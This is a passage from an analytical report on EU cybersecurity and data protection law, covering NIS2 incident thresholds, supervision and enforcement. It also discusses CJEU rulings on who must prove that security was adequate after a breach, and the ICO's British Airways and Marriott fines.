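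Many requirements have no qualifier. For instance, companies must use separate credentials for administrator accounts and keep logs for a period they have set in advance. A company that skips one of these requirements cannot rely on the documentation rule. It could argue that it is small or has low exposure to risk, but Article 2 mentions those factors in connection with complying with the annex, so they are a better argument for simplifying a measure than for omitting it.

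### When an incident is significant

Companies must report "significant" incidents under NIS2, and the regulation sets numerical thresholds for the eleven kinds of business it covers. Under Article 3, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is lower. The percentage sets the threshold for companies with a turnover below €10 million, so a company with a turnover of €4 million has a threshold of €200,000. Because potential losses count, a company may have to report an attack that it stopped in time. Incidents that involve the theft of trade secrets or cause a death are significant regardless of the sum involved.

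Further thresholds depend on the service. For a cloud provider, an incident is significant if it causes a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, or if it reduces availability for more than an hour for over 5% of the provider's EU users or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller. For trust services, the limit for a complete outage is 20 minutes.

Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces the rule that incidents which are not individually significant count as one significant incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. Two outages within six months that each cost a large provider €300,000 because of the same faulty update would count. The annex requires companies to check for such patterns every quarter. The thresholds determine what a company must report, not whether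 its security was adequate.

### Arguments for and against the list

The main argument for a list is that it gives companies certainty, as a speed limit does for drivers. Some in the industry wanted more detail. In its comments on ENISA's draft guidance, ECSO (2025), a European cybersecurity industry body, asked for concrete examples of frameworks and maturity models that companies could use, and for examples of the relevant evidence.

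A list also makes companies easier to compare and inspect, since authorities in different countries can ask about the same numbered point. GRC Report's *ENISA Publishes Technical Guidance to Help Companies Comply with NIS2 Cybersecurity Rules* quotes ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, as saying that the agency was pushing for "more alignment and simplification". ENISA's guidance includes a table matching each requirement to international standards and national frameworks, so a company can reuse work from an earlier audit. The table does not establish that a certificate under one of those standards covers everything in the annex.

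Lists also go out of date, and point 11.6.2 of the annex already has. It requires companies to change login credentials "at predefined intervals". The US standards agency NIST has advised against routine password changes since 2017, because people tend to respond by choosing weak variations of the old password. Moulinos and Theocharidou recommend changing passwords "as necessary", such as after a security incident. Since the requirement has no qualifier, a company that follows the newer advice cannot simply document its reasons for departing from the requirement, and its safest course is probably to set a very long interval. ENISA can revise its guidance at any time, but changing the annex requires an amendment to the regulation.

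Box-ticking is harder to measure. Skadden's *NIS2 Update* (2025) advised companies planning their 2026 security budgets to give priority to "the greatest enforcement risks". That is sensible legal advice, but the gap most likely to lead to a fine may not be the one most likely to harm customers. A checklist can also be wrong. The guidance tells companies to keep backup logs for at least as long as the period between reviews, yet its examples of evidence include a retention period *shorter* than the review period. An inspector who followed that example literally would give companies credit for deleting logs before anyone had read them. Heading 7 of the annex does guard against box-ticking by requiring companies to assess whether they implement and maintain their measures effectively.

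The same annex covers a global social network and a small managed service provider, so its requirements do not suit every company. The guidance makes some allowance for this. It recommends reviewing user accounts at least every quarter but accepts once a year for the smallest companies, and it notes that physically separating parts of a network is not feasible in a fully software-defined environment such as a cloud. The qualifiers exist for such cases, but each use creates paperwork, and a small company may find it cheaper to install an unnecessary control than to explain why it does not need it.

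These drawbacks seem acceptable in a field with decades of tested controls, where an outdated item is usually inconvenient rather than dangerous. They would matter more where good practice still changes from month to month, as it does in the field covered by the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice.

### The 2026 proposals to amend NIS2

In January 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) set out targeted changes to NIS2, one of which would give lists like the annex more weight. NIS2 currently lets member states set stricter requirements than the directive does. Karniyevich's *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, they could no longer add national requirements to measures that the Commission has specified in an implementing act. A cloud provider would gain certainty, but a national authority that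 noticed an outdated item could not add a better control and would have to wait for the Commission to act.

The National Law Review's *European Commission Announces New Cybersecurity Package* (2026) reports that the proposal would also make it easier to use European cybersecurity certificates as evidence of compliance, and would require certain companies hit by ransomware to report whether they paid, how much and to whom. Very small DNS providers would fall outside NIS2, and many slightly larger companies would move to the less closely supervised of its two classes. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* concludes that the core duties to manage risk would not change materially.

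The proposal is not yet law. *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps* (2026), by the compliance company Bright Defense, found no sign of final adoption as of 18 June 2026. The Commission was aiming for political agreement by early 2027, after which member states would have a year to change their laws. Their record suggests some would take longer. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them in November 2024 for failing to implement the original directive in full, and sent formal warnings to 19 in May 2025.

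A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change how companies report incidents. The Commission wanted a single EU entry point for reports required under several laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They prefer one entry point in each country, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They also support a longer deadline for notifying personal data breaches under the GDPR. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

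## Inspecting before or after something goes wrong: supervision under NIS2

A company can have a written policy for every heading in the Commission's annex and still leave its servers unpatched, so the effect of NIS2 depends partly on who checks and when. Essential and important entities owe the same security duties under Article 21, but authorities need some sign of a violation before inspecting an important entity, and not before inspecting an essential one.

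### How an organisation gets its class

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the official text of NIS2, sorts organisations mainly by sector and size. Annex I covers "sectors of high criticality", such as energy, transport, banking, health and drinking water. Annex II covers other critical sectors, including food, chemicals and waste. Under the EU's standard size definitions, a company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It is large if it has 250 or more staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million.

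An electricity distributor with 400 employees is an essential entity, because energy is in Annex I and the company is large. A dairy with 400 employees is an important entity, because food is in Annex II, and it would normally still be one with 4,000 employees. If the distributor had only 200 employees and a turnover of €30 million, it would normally be an important entity too. Most companies below medium size fall outside NIS2.

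Some organisations are essential whatever their size, including central government bodies and companies that run a top-level domain such as .eu. A government can also classify a smaller organisation as essential if, for example, its failure could seriously affect public health. The water company with 60 employees that is a town's only supplier would be important by size, but its government could classify it as essential. Staff elsewhere in a corporate group normally count towards an organisation's size, so a 40-person subsidiary may rank as large, although governments may make an exception if its computer systems are independent of the group's.

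Each country had to draw up a list of its essential and important entities by 17 April 2025, and must review it at least every two years. Countries may let organisations register themselves. This saves officials from searching for them, but the list then misses any company that does not know, or does not admit, that the law covers it.

### What an authority may do to each class

| Power | Essential entities (Article 32) | Important entities (Article 33) |
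|---|---|---|
| When the authority may act | At any time | When evidence, an indication or information suggests a breach |
| Inspections | On site and remote, including random checks | On site and remote |
| Security audits | Regular, targeted and ad hoc | Targeted |
| Security scans and requests for evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings, binding instructions, orders and fines | Yes | Yes, with a lower ceiling for fines |
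| Appointing an officer to monitor compliance | Yes | Not listed |
| Suspending a certificate or a senior manager | Yes | Not listed |

These are minimum powers, so national law can go further. The threshold for acting against an important entity is also low. Article 33 refers to an alleged breach rather than a proven one, and a recital allows the information to come from other authorities, citizens, the media or public sources. A newspaper interview with a former employee of the dairy could be enough to justify a visit.

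An authority that requests documents or evidence must state the purpose and specify what it wants. If it orders a targeted audit by an independent body, the authority receives the results and the company normally pays, so an auditor who hopes for repeat business may hesitate to write a damning report.

The dairy also has less paperwork, because under the same recital important entities should not have to document their compliance systematically. But the Commission's implementing regulation still requires a cloud provider in the same class to document its exceptions.

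### From a warning to the suspension of a manager

Suppose inspectors find that the distributor's engineers can reach its control systems from home with only a password. The authority must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it reasonable time to reply, unless it has to act immediately to prevent or respond to an incident. It can then issue a warning, or a binding instruction to add a second login step by a certain date. It can also order the company to carry out an auditor's recommendations or to make the violation public, and can add a fine to any of these measures. The directive does not require a warning before an order or a fine.

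If warnings, instructions or orders prove ineffective, the authority sets the company a final deadline. The authority may suspend a certificate or authorisation for some or all of the company's services, or ask the competent body to do so, only if the company misses that deadline. It may then also ask a court or similar body to bar the chief executive or legal representative temporarily from managing the company. Both measures end once the company has fixed the problems, and neither applies to public administration. For a power distributor, barring the chief executive is probably the more credible threat, since no authority would want to cut off a town's electricity because of weak login security.

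The directive always treats certain conduct as a serious infringement, including repeated violations, failing to report or remedy a significant incident, ignoring binding instructions, obstructing an audit and giving false information. Most of these concern how a company responds to a problem, so a distributor that admits the weakness and repairs it quickly is in a much better position than one that conceals it.

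A single incident can involve breaches of both NIS2 and the GDPR, for instance if an intruder copies customers' records. If the data protection authority fines the company, the NIS2 authority may not add a second fine for the same conduct, but it can still issue warnings and orders.

### What the board has to do

Article 20 requires an organisation's "management body", usually its board of directors, to approve and oversee its security measures. Members must take training so that they can assess the risks. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Laws And Regulations EU Cybersecurity Regulatory Landscape* describes personal liability for managers as one of the most important changes from the earlier directive.

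A director's personal risk depends largely on national law. In Romania, according to TechRider.ro's *Directiva NIS2 a intrat în vigoare în România*, managers can face penalties if they fail to supervise the measures, provide the resources, appoint a person responsible for NIS2 or attend training. NIS2 does not require countries to make managers liable to customers or other outsiders who suffer damage. Its harmonised fines cover breaches of Article 21 on security and Article 23 on reporting, so a board whose only breach is skipping its training faces whatever penalty national law sets.

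For example, the distributor's head of IT might ask for €300,000 to replace the remote access system, and the board might postpone the decision for a year. If an intruder gets in during that year, the minutes will show who accepted the risk and on what information. This gives directors a reason to ask better questions, but it may also tempt them to buy reports that protect the board without making the network more secure.

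### Transposition by late 2026

Authorities can use these powers only where national law provides them, and most countries were late in fully transposing NIS2. The European Commission sent its first formal letters about the delay to every member state except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania (*The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2*, 2024). It warned 19 countries again in May 2025, and 11 of them had complied by that August, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*.

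On 8 July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice over delays in transposing NIS2. Hunton's *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays* reports that the Commission asked for a lump sum, plus daily penalties until each country notifies full transposition. In August, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the Netherlands had since transposed the directive, while Ireland's bill was still before parliament.

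Ireland's delay in passing its law also affects other countries, because many large American technology companies run their European business from Ireland. Only Ireland has jurisdiction over a cloud provider that makes its security decisions in Dublin, so a French or German authority cannot simply step in to supervise it while the Irish law is pending.

### The first fine in Romania

On 29 September 2026 Romania's cybersecurity authority, the DNSC, fined a central government body 50,000 lei (roughly €10,000) for missing a legal deadline for "notification", according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *DNSC aplică prima sancțiune contravențională unei instituții publice pentru nerespectarea obligației*. Digi24's *Prima instituție publică, amendată de DNSC pentru nerespectarea obligației de notificare* reports that the DNSC did not name the body or describe the circumstances.

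It is unclear what the body failed to notify. The DNSC's statement linked notification to the timely handling of incidents, which suggests a late incident report. WebFixer's *NIS2 pentru IMM-uri* (2026), an article by a web agency, instead says the fine was for late registration with the authority. In an interview from earlier that month, reported in Grosereanu's *Se scriu deja primele amenzi pentru firmele care nu respectă noile obligații* (2026), the DNSC's deputy head said that the first fines would be for failure to register, followed by missed deadlines for documents, and that the authority would start with the lowest amounts. This supports WebFixer's explanation.

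On either reading, the authority only had to compare a date with a deadline, so the case offers no guidance on which security measures are appropriate or proportionate. Published NIS2 audits, orders or fines that address that question are hard to find. There may be unpublished ones, because the directive's enforcement chapter does not require authorities to publish their decisions. For now, a company that wants to know how regulators judge whether security is adequate will learn more from GDPR cases.

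### What inspections find and what they cost

An authority that acts only after a breach reaches only the companies that were successfully attacked and noticed it. A company that keeps no logs may never discover an intrusion, so poor monitoring makes it less likely to come to the authority's attention. An inspector who asks for last month's logs can quickly find that there are none. Inspection can also reveal backups that cannot be restored, a problem that a company may otherwise miss for years, until ransomware locks the originals.

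An investigation after a breach shows which weakness mattered, whereas an inspector sees a sample of systems on a particular day and may check controls that no attacker would have tested. But the first serious failure at a hospital or power grid may kill people, which is the best reason to inspect before it happens.

Inspecting every organisation would take far more staff than most authorities could hire. TechRider.ro cites an estimate that 15,000 to 20,000 organisations in Romania fall under the new rules, compared with about 1,000 under the old directive. Suppose a country has 18,000 such organisations. The other figures in this example are invented: 3,000 of the organisations are essential, an audit takes two inspectors ten working days, and an inspector works 200 days a year. Each inspector can then do the equivalent of ten audits a year.

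| Invented inspection plan | Audits per year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every essential entity once in three years | 1,000 | 100 |
| Every organisation once in three years | 6,000 | 600 |

Splitting organisations into classes thus cuts the work to a sixth, but an authority may still lack even 100 trained inspectors. Pană (2026), in *DNSC funcţionează cu 20% din personalul prevăzut de lege*, reported that the Romanian authority had a fifth of the staff that the law provides for, in a year when cyberattacks had doubled. An authority this short of staff can still easily scan internet-facing systems and check who has registered, but it can seldom send inspectors to check that backups work. NIS2 allows authorities to set priorities according to risk, so a low-priority essential entity may in practice see an inspector only after an incident, much like an important entity.

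One country's staffing problem does not prove that others have it. NIS2 lets experts from other member states examine an authority's funding, skills and staff in peer reviews, but countries take part voluntarily and decide whether to publish the results. Other EU laws rely less on national inspectors. The DSA makes very large platforms pay for yearly independent audits, and the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself.

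Sector and size are also rough measures of risk. A company with 100 employees that manages computer networks for 30 hospitals would normally be classed as important, so an authority would wait for a sign of trouble before inspecting it. An attacker who broke into it might reach all 30 hospitals at once, including those that the authority inspects regularly. NIS2 partly addresses this by letting the government reclassify the company as essential and by requiring the hospitals to examine the security of their direct suppliers. Both measures work only if somebody notices how many hospitals depend on the same firm, which is hard for an understaffed regulator.

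## What a breach proves: the Court of Justice on evidence and burden of proof

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts, which decide the facts. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), Case C-340/21, it confirmed that a break-in alone does not prove a violation of the GDPR's security duty. It also settled who must prove that security was adequate when a victim claims compensation. According to Porcedda (2024), this was the court's first judgment on data breaches under the GDPR.

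### The hack of the Bulgarian revenue agency

On 15 July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and published personal data from it online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known in the case as VB, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510), saying she feared that somebody would misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

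The agency produced documents about its security measures and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. In 2020 a court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the CJEU five questions:

- Does a hack by outsiders show that the security measures were inadequate?
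- How closely must a court examine the measures?
- Who has to prove that they were adequate, and does an expert's report settle the matter?
- Does the hackers' guilt release the agency from liability?
- Can fear of future misuse count as damage?

### Why the law accepts some risk

The CJEU answered no to the first question. It began with the wording of Article 32, which requires security "appropriate to the risk". Matching protection to risk implies that some risk will remain. The recitals support this reading, because they refer to measures to "mitigate" risks rather than eliminate them.

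The court also relied on the controller's duty to demonstrate that its measures comply. That duty would be pointless for a hacked controller if every breach proved a violation. The court found further support in the rule on compensation, which exempts a controller from liability if it proves it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

Some of the judgment's language is stricter. The court described the required measures as intended to avoid any breach "in so far as it is at all possible", and said the law must encourage controllers to do everything in their power. A claimant could quote these phrases to argue that a controller should have installed every available safeguard. But under the same judgment, courts must consider the cost of implementation, so the phrases cannot mean that expense is irrelevant.

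### What a court has to examine

Under Article 32, a court first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for people, considering how likely and severe they are. It then checks whether the measures suited those risks, given the other factors in the article. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court must still review their substance, including how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice.

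Suppose the online pharmacy from the earlier example has a sensible policy of rejecting passwords that appear on lists of stolen ones, but last updated its list three years ago. The check misses every password stolen since then, and a court that read only the policy would not know.

According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, proposed weighing the individual's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. The judgment mentions cost but not the particular controller's technological capacity. A company that failed to install a common safeguard because its staff did not know how would therefore have a weak defence.

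A court does not always need an expert's report, because it may have other evidence, such as a recent review by an independent authority. If there is a report, even a favourable one, the court must still make its own assessment. The CJEU otherwise left the rules on evidence to each country, so a Bulgarian court and a German court may investigate the same hack differently.

Companies can also dispute which data they have to protect. Attackers who installed malware on tills at the British retailer DSG obtained many card numbers without the holders' names, and DSG argued that these were not personal data in the attackers' hands. In 2026 the Court of Appeal in England held that the duty covers data from which the company itself can identify people (Ashfords, *The Security Duty*, 2026). The case arose under the UK's pre-GDPR law and does not bind EU courts, but it would make little sense to judge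 a company's safeguards by what a particular attacker knew.

### Why the controller has to prove its case

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the controller must ensure appropriate security and be able to demonstrate it. The CJEU held that this article, read with Articles 24 and 32, creates a general rule that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. The rule also applies to claims for compensation, since nothing in the GDPR exempts them from it.

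The court also reasoned that controllers have more incentive to protect data if they know they will have to justify their measures, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove the measures inadequate. VB, for instance, could hardly have known how the revenue agency configured its servers or who read its security logs.

William Fry's *High Court Judgment On GDPR Representative Actions* (2026) reports that the Irish High Court requires a claimant to establish the facts that bring a GDPR duty into play before the company has to show that it complied. Microsoft had argued that the burden stayed with the claimant when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sued it over an online advertising platform. There is a reasonable argument for Microsoft's position, since a duty to demonstrate compliance could simply mean keeping records for the regulator, without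 changing who has to prove what in a civil trial.

For a hacked company, the difference is probably small. A customer would have to show that the company held her personal data, which is usually easy. The security duty would then apply, and the company would have to prove that it complied. The Irish court also held that a defendant who argues that it complied must set out the facts it relies on.

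### Hackers and careless employees

A controller is liable for a breach caused by criminals if its own violation of the GDPR made the attack possible. It can avoid paying by proving that the violation did not cause the damage. For example, if the pharmacy failed to encrypt its backup tapes, but the hackers entered through the website and never touched the tapes, the missing encryption did not cause the customers' loss.

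A month later, the court considered a mistake by employees in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024), Case C-687/21. A man bought a household appliance on credit at a German electronics shop. Another customer jumped the queue at the collection counter, and staff handed that customer the appliance and the buyer's contract, which showed the buyer's income, employer and bank details. The shop recovered everything within half an hour and offered the buyer free delivery, but he sued.

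The CJEU held that such a mistake can indicate inadequate measures, because it may result from poor organisation, but does not prove that the measures were inadequate. The national court must consider all the evidence the shop offers. The German court had already suggested handling collections separately from contracts, or sending the contracts to the counter internally instead of handing them to customers. The shop's best answer would be to show how it normally kept contracts away from other customers, and why that system was reasonable even though it failed once.

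An employer has to ensure that its staff follow its instructions, and cannot avoid liability by proving only that it gave them. The CJEU held this in *juris* (Case C-741/21, April 2024), where a German company had kept using a customer's data for marketing after he objected several times. The company blamed an employee who had ignored instructions. As in hacking cases, the employer has to prove that no violation of its own caused the damage. The case was about marketing rather than a security failure, but the court applied the same reasoning to data breaches committed by staff.

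### Proving harm

Even if the controller cannot show that its security was appropriate, the claimant must still prove that she suffered damage and that the violation caused it. In VB's case, the CJEU accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. The man who bought the appliance had a weaker claim because the other customer never learned what the contract said, and a purely hypothetical risk does not justify compensation.

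National courts differ on how much proof they require. The CJEU said in *juris* that loss of control over personal data *may* be damage if the person shows that they actually suffered such damage, however slight. In November 2025 the German Federal Court of Justice repeated its view that mere loss of control counts as damage, in a case about a music streaming service whose user data had appeared on the darknet (Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026)).

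In August 2026, CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele discussed a cyberattack on Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate in a television interview. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) quotes her as saying that harm had already occurred, and reports her view that all 1.2 million victims had a right to compensation. She also said that the directorate could have avoided the incident. The interview was not a judgment, however, and a court would still have to let the directorate prove that its measures were appropriate. After an attack, people can usually name a safeguard that would have stopped it, but that safeguard may have been too expensive or unproven at the time.

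### Damages and fines

The three CJEU judgments arose from claims for compensation. Different rules apply when an authority wants to impose a fine, because a fine is essentially meant to punish. The CJEU contrasted this in the appliance case with compensation, which is meant to repair damage. EU law presumes that anyone facing a punitive sanction is innocent, so the authority has to prove the infringement.

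| Question | Claim for compensation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Was the security adequate? | The controller must prove that it was | The authority must establish that it was not |
| Was the controller at fault? | Courts presume so unless it proves otherwise | The authority must establish intent or negligence |
| Did anyone suffer harm? | The claimant must prove it | The authority can fine without it, but harm affects the amount |
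| Does the gravity of the violation matter? | Not to the amount | Yes |

The same facts can therefore lead to different results depending on who brings the case. Suppose the pharmacy deletes its login records after 30 days and discovers an attack 90 days after it happened. If a customer sues, the missing records weaken the pharmacy's defence, because it cannot show that its controls were working. An authority would normally need positive evidence of a weakness, such as test results or the decision to delete the records so early.

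Accountability still makes the authority's work easier. The authority can demand the controller's documents, and a controller that has none may have violated its duty to be able to demonstrate compliance. The authority might also argue that the lack of evidence alone proves a violation of Article 32, since the CJEU described the controller's burden of proof as a general rule. None of the three judgments decides whether that would be enough for a fine.

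### Notified breaches and fines

If a breach does not prove a violation, many breaches should end without a penalty, and the available figures fit this. Organisations in Europe notified an average of 443 personal data breaches a day, or about 162,000 a year, according to the law firm DLA Piper's latest annual survey (*Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day*, 2026). GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* gives a total of 2,161 GDPR fines for 2025, taken from the EDPB's annual report.

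Even if all those fines had concerned security, they would amount to about one for every 75 notifications. The actual rate of security fines is lower because the total includes fines for other violations. Ireland's largest fine that year, €530 million against TikTok, concerned transfers of data to China, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. An EU-wide count of security fines alone is hard to find.

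The comparison is also rough because DLA Piper's survey includes countries outside the EU, and a fine issued in 2025 may relate to a breach several years earlier. National practice varies widely. Ireland issued four fines in 2025 and Slovakia 542, though the Slovak fines averaged less than €900. Summaries of the same EDPB report differ on which country issued the most fines. GRC Report, for example, names Germany, with 499.

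The small share of fines also does not mean that authorities found the other organisations' security adequate, because many notified breaches are minor and an authority with few staff may close a file without examining the measures. Organisations also do not notify every breach. When the daily average was 363 notifications, DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey January 2025* (2025) suggested that organisations were becoming warier of reporting because an investigation, a fine or compensation claims might follow. The later rise to 443 may mean that this reluctance has eased or that there were more attacks.

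### The missing acquittals

Published decisions that expressly hold a hacked organisation's measures to be adequate are also hard to find. The Sofia court's dismissal of VB's claim is not an example, because the court required her to prove that the agency had failed to take adequate measures.

The nearest example comes from a savings bank in the German state of Hesse. SCL's *CJEU rules that a supervisory authority is not required to exercise* (2024) describes how an employee repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The bank reported the breach to the state's data protection authority, which declined to impose a sanction (Peterka & Partners). The dispute reached the CJEU, which ruled in September 2024 that an authority does not have to use its corrective powers in every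 case. The court did not decide whether the bank's access controls were appropriate.

Cases like this seldom become public. An authority that fines a company has to give reasons and often publishes them, but one that drops a case may only send a letter, which the company has little reason to publicise. The Hesse case became known because it went to court. The published record therefore consists mostly of decisions like those against British Airways and Marriott, in which the authority found serious failings.

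Published enforcement decisions can give a misleading picture of how often a breach results from inadequate security. Suppose 1,000 organisations report a breach and 300 of them had inadequate security. The authority pursues the 20 worst cases and finds a violation in each. The published decisions then show 20 violations in 20 cases, although 70% of the organisations that reported a breach had adequate security.

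A cautious company may conclude from such a record that any breach will lead to a finding against it, and buy more protection than the law requires. A less careful one may assume that anything better than the gross failings in the published cases is safe, overlooking the 280 organisations with inadequate security that the authority never pursued. The decisions mostly cover basic failures and give little guidance on borderline ones, where companies most need it.

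Compensation claims could fill some of this gap, because if a controller proved that its measures were appropriate, the court would explain why in its judgment. But a claimant must also prove damage, and a court that finds none can dismiss the claim without examining the security. The parties may also settle before judgment.

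## Judging security measures after a breach: British Airways, Marriott, Meta and later cases

Courts have published few judgments on whether a hacked organisation's security was adequate, so for now the best guide is the reasoning data protection authorities give when they impose fines. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued two of the most detailed decisions in October 2020, against British Airways and the hotel company Marriott. The UK had left the EU, but the GDPR still applied there during a transition period. The ICO acted as lead authority in both cases and had to submit its draft decisions to its EU counterparts.

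### How the attacker reached British Airways' customers

On 22 June 2018 an attacker logged in to British Airways' network with the password of someone in Trinidad and Tobago who worked for Swissport, a cargo contractor. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the login should have given access only to the few applications Swissport needed, through a gateway for remote users. The attacker broke out of that restricted area, brought in hacking tools and found a file containing an administrator's username and password in plain text. That account gave almost unlimited control over part of the network.

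A month later the attacker found log files with the details of about 108,000 payment cards. The airline had no reason to keep them, but a test feature had been recording card details on the live system by mistake since December 2015. The logs were deleted after 95 days, which limited the loss. In August the attacker altered the airline's website so that for 15 days it copied customers' card details to BAways.com, a site the attacker controlled. Bookings went through normally, so customers had no reason to suspect anything.

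An outsider told British Airways about the attack on 5 September. The airline contained the problem within 90 minutes and informed the ICO, the banks and most of the affected customers the next day. By then the attacker had been inside the network for 75 days and may have accessed the data of about 429,612 people. The ICO doubted whether the airline would ever have detected the attack itself.

### What the ICO expected of British Airways

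The ICO went through the attack step by step and named measures that would have prevented each step or limited the damage. Of the 243 applications on the login gateway, 13 did not require multi-factor authentication, although the airline's own policy required it for all remote access. British Airways said it had made an exception after a risk assessment, but it could not find the assessment. The ICO concluded that nobody could tell whether the airline had considered the risk, the cost or the alternatives. Accepting logins only from approved internet addresses, or using a secure connection between fixed sites, would have been an appropriate alternative to multi-factor authentication, but British Airways had done neither.

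Once inside, the attacker could run programs that no cargo contractor needed. The ICO expected the airline to follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access their job requires. Companies can do this by listing the programs a user may run and blocking all others. The Microsoft software that British Airways already used included tools for this. Citrix, which made the gateway, had published advice in 2016 on how to remove unnecessary functions.

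British Airways also had no alerts for two signs of the attack. The attacker tried and failed three times to log in to a system administrator account, and later switched on a disabled guest account and gave it administrator rights. The airline had no system for detecting unauthorised changes to its website's code, although the payment card industry's security standard requires companies to check critical files at least weekly. The ICO accepted that monitoring such a large network is complex, but said the airline could have watched for the riskiest actions.

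The ICO held that these measures were mature and affordable, but it did not estimate their cost. An estimate would have added little for tools that came with existing software. The notice is less useful to a company that must decide, as the online pharmacy did, whether a risk justifies an expensive control.

British Airways argued that the attack was sophisticated and that the ICO had ignored the rest of its security programme. The ICO answered that many of the methods were well known, and that the airline's extensive preparations for the GDPR had missed all the weaknesses the attacker used. British Airways also argued that airlines should not have to meet the same security standards as other industries. The ICO rejected this, saying that the relevant factors were the data a company handles and the steps it takes to protect them.

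### Marriott and inherited systems

The Marriott case began in 2014, when an attacker broke into the reservation system of the hotel group Starwood. Marriott acquired Starwood in 2016, and nobody noticed the attacker until September 2018. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) gives the total as 339 million guest records, 30.1 million of them associated with the European Economic Area. The ICO judged only the last four months, from the day the GDPR began to apply, so the case was about what Marriott should have done to find an intruder who was already there.

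The ICO found four failings. Marriott did not adequately monitor privileged accounts, did not adequately monitor databases, did not restrict which programs could run on critical systems, and encrypted only some passport numbers without a convincing reason. Its security alerts covered only the tables that contained payment card data, so the attacker could copy other tables into files unnoticed. An alert went off only when the attacker touched a table with card data. The ICO considered it reasonable to give card data extra protection but not to leave the other tables without any alerts.

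Marriott pointed out that it had planned to shut down the Starwood systems and move the data to its own before the GDPR began to apply, but the move was delayed until the end of 2018. The ICO accepted that a planned closure can affect which measures are appropriate, but held that a company must still secure the data it is using. A company might reasonably decide not to rebuild a system that will close in six months, yet still have to switch on its logs. Marriott also could not share the blame with Accenture, which managed the reservation database for it.

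Marriott won one important argument, about multi-factor authentication. It had relied on independent assessors, who checked its compliance with the payment card standard and advised on where it needed the extra login step. The ICO initially criticised this reliance, but eventually accepted that it had not breached the GDPR. However, the ICO did not accept compliance with the card standard as evidence that Marriott protected personal data in general. Outside advice can therefore excuse a company on the specific point the adviser examined, but does little to excuse failures in the rest of its security.

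### Why both fines fell by more than 80%

In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.39 million and Marriott £99.2 million. The final fines were much lower (Clifford Chance, *UK Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty*, 2020).

| Stage | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Fine proposed in July 2019 | £183.39 million | £99.2 million |
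| New starting point | £30 million | £28 million |
| After a 20% reduction for mitigating factors | £24 million | £22.4 million |
| After a reduction for Covid-19 | £20 million | £18.4 million |

Most of the reduction in both fines came from lower starting points, set before any discounts. The ICO had calculated the proposed fines with an unpublished internal procedure based mainly on turnover. Both companies objected, and in December 2019 the ICO agreed not to use it. The new starting points account for about £153 million of the £163 million reduction for British Airways and about £71 million of the £81 million reduction for Marriott. The ICO wrote that it reached British Airways' starting point of £30 million by weighing the seriousness of the breach, the airline's size and other factors, but it did not show a calculation.

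The ICO gave both companies the 20% reduction partly because they had acted quickly to limit the damage. It also counted the press coverage, which had warned other companies, and the harm to each company's reputation. The last two are strange reasons to lower a fine, since a worse failure will usually attract more coverage. The ICO also reduced British Airways' fine by £4 million under its Covid-19 policy, even though it found that the airline and its parent company could afford the fine.

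The lower fines are therefore weak evidence that the ICO had changed its mind on security. It dropped some findings but kept the central one, that both companies had breached Articles 5(1)(f) and 32. For British Airways, it no longer relied on the Article 25 duty to build in data protection, and it dated the end of the infringement to 5 September 2018 rather than 16 November. For Marriott, it dropped the charges of late notification and of failing to inform customers properly.

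### Meta's two fines and the articles behind them

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. In September 2024 it fined the company €91 million for storing some users' passwords in plain text on internal systems. Meta had found the problem itself and said in 2019 that it would notify hundreds of millions of Facebook users. Employees had reportedly been able to read some of the passwords since 2012. Meta said it had corrected the error immediately and had no evidence that anybody had abused the passwords.

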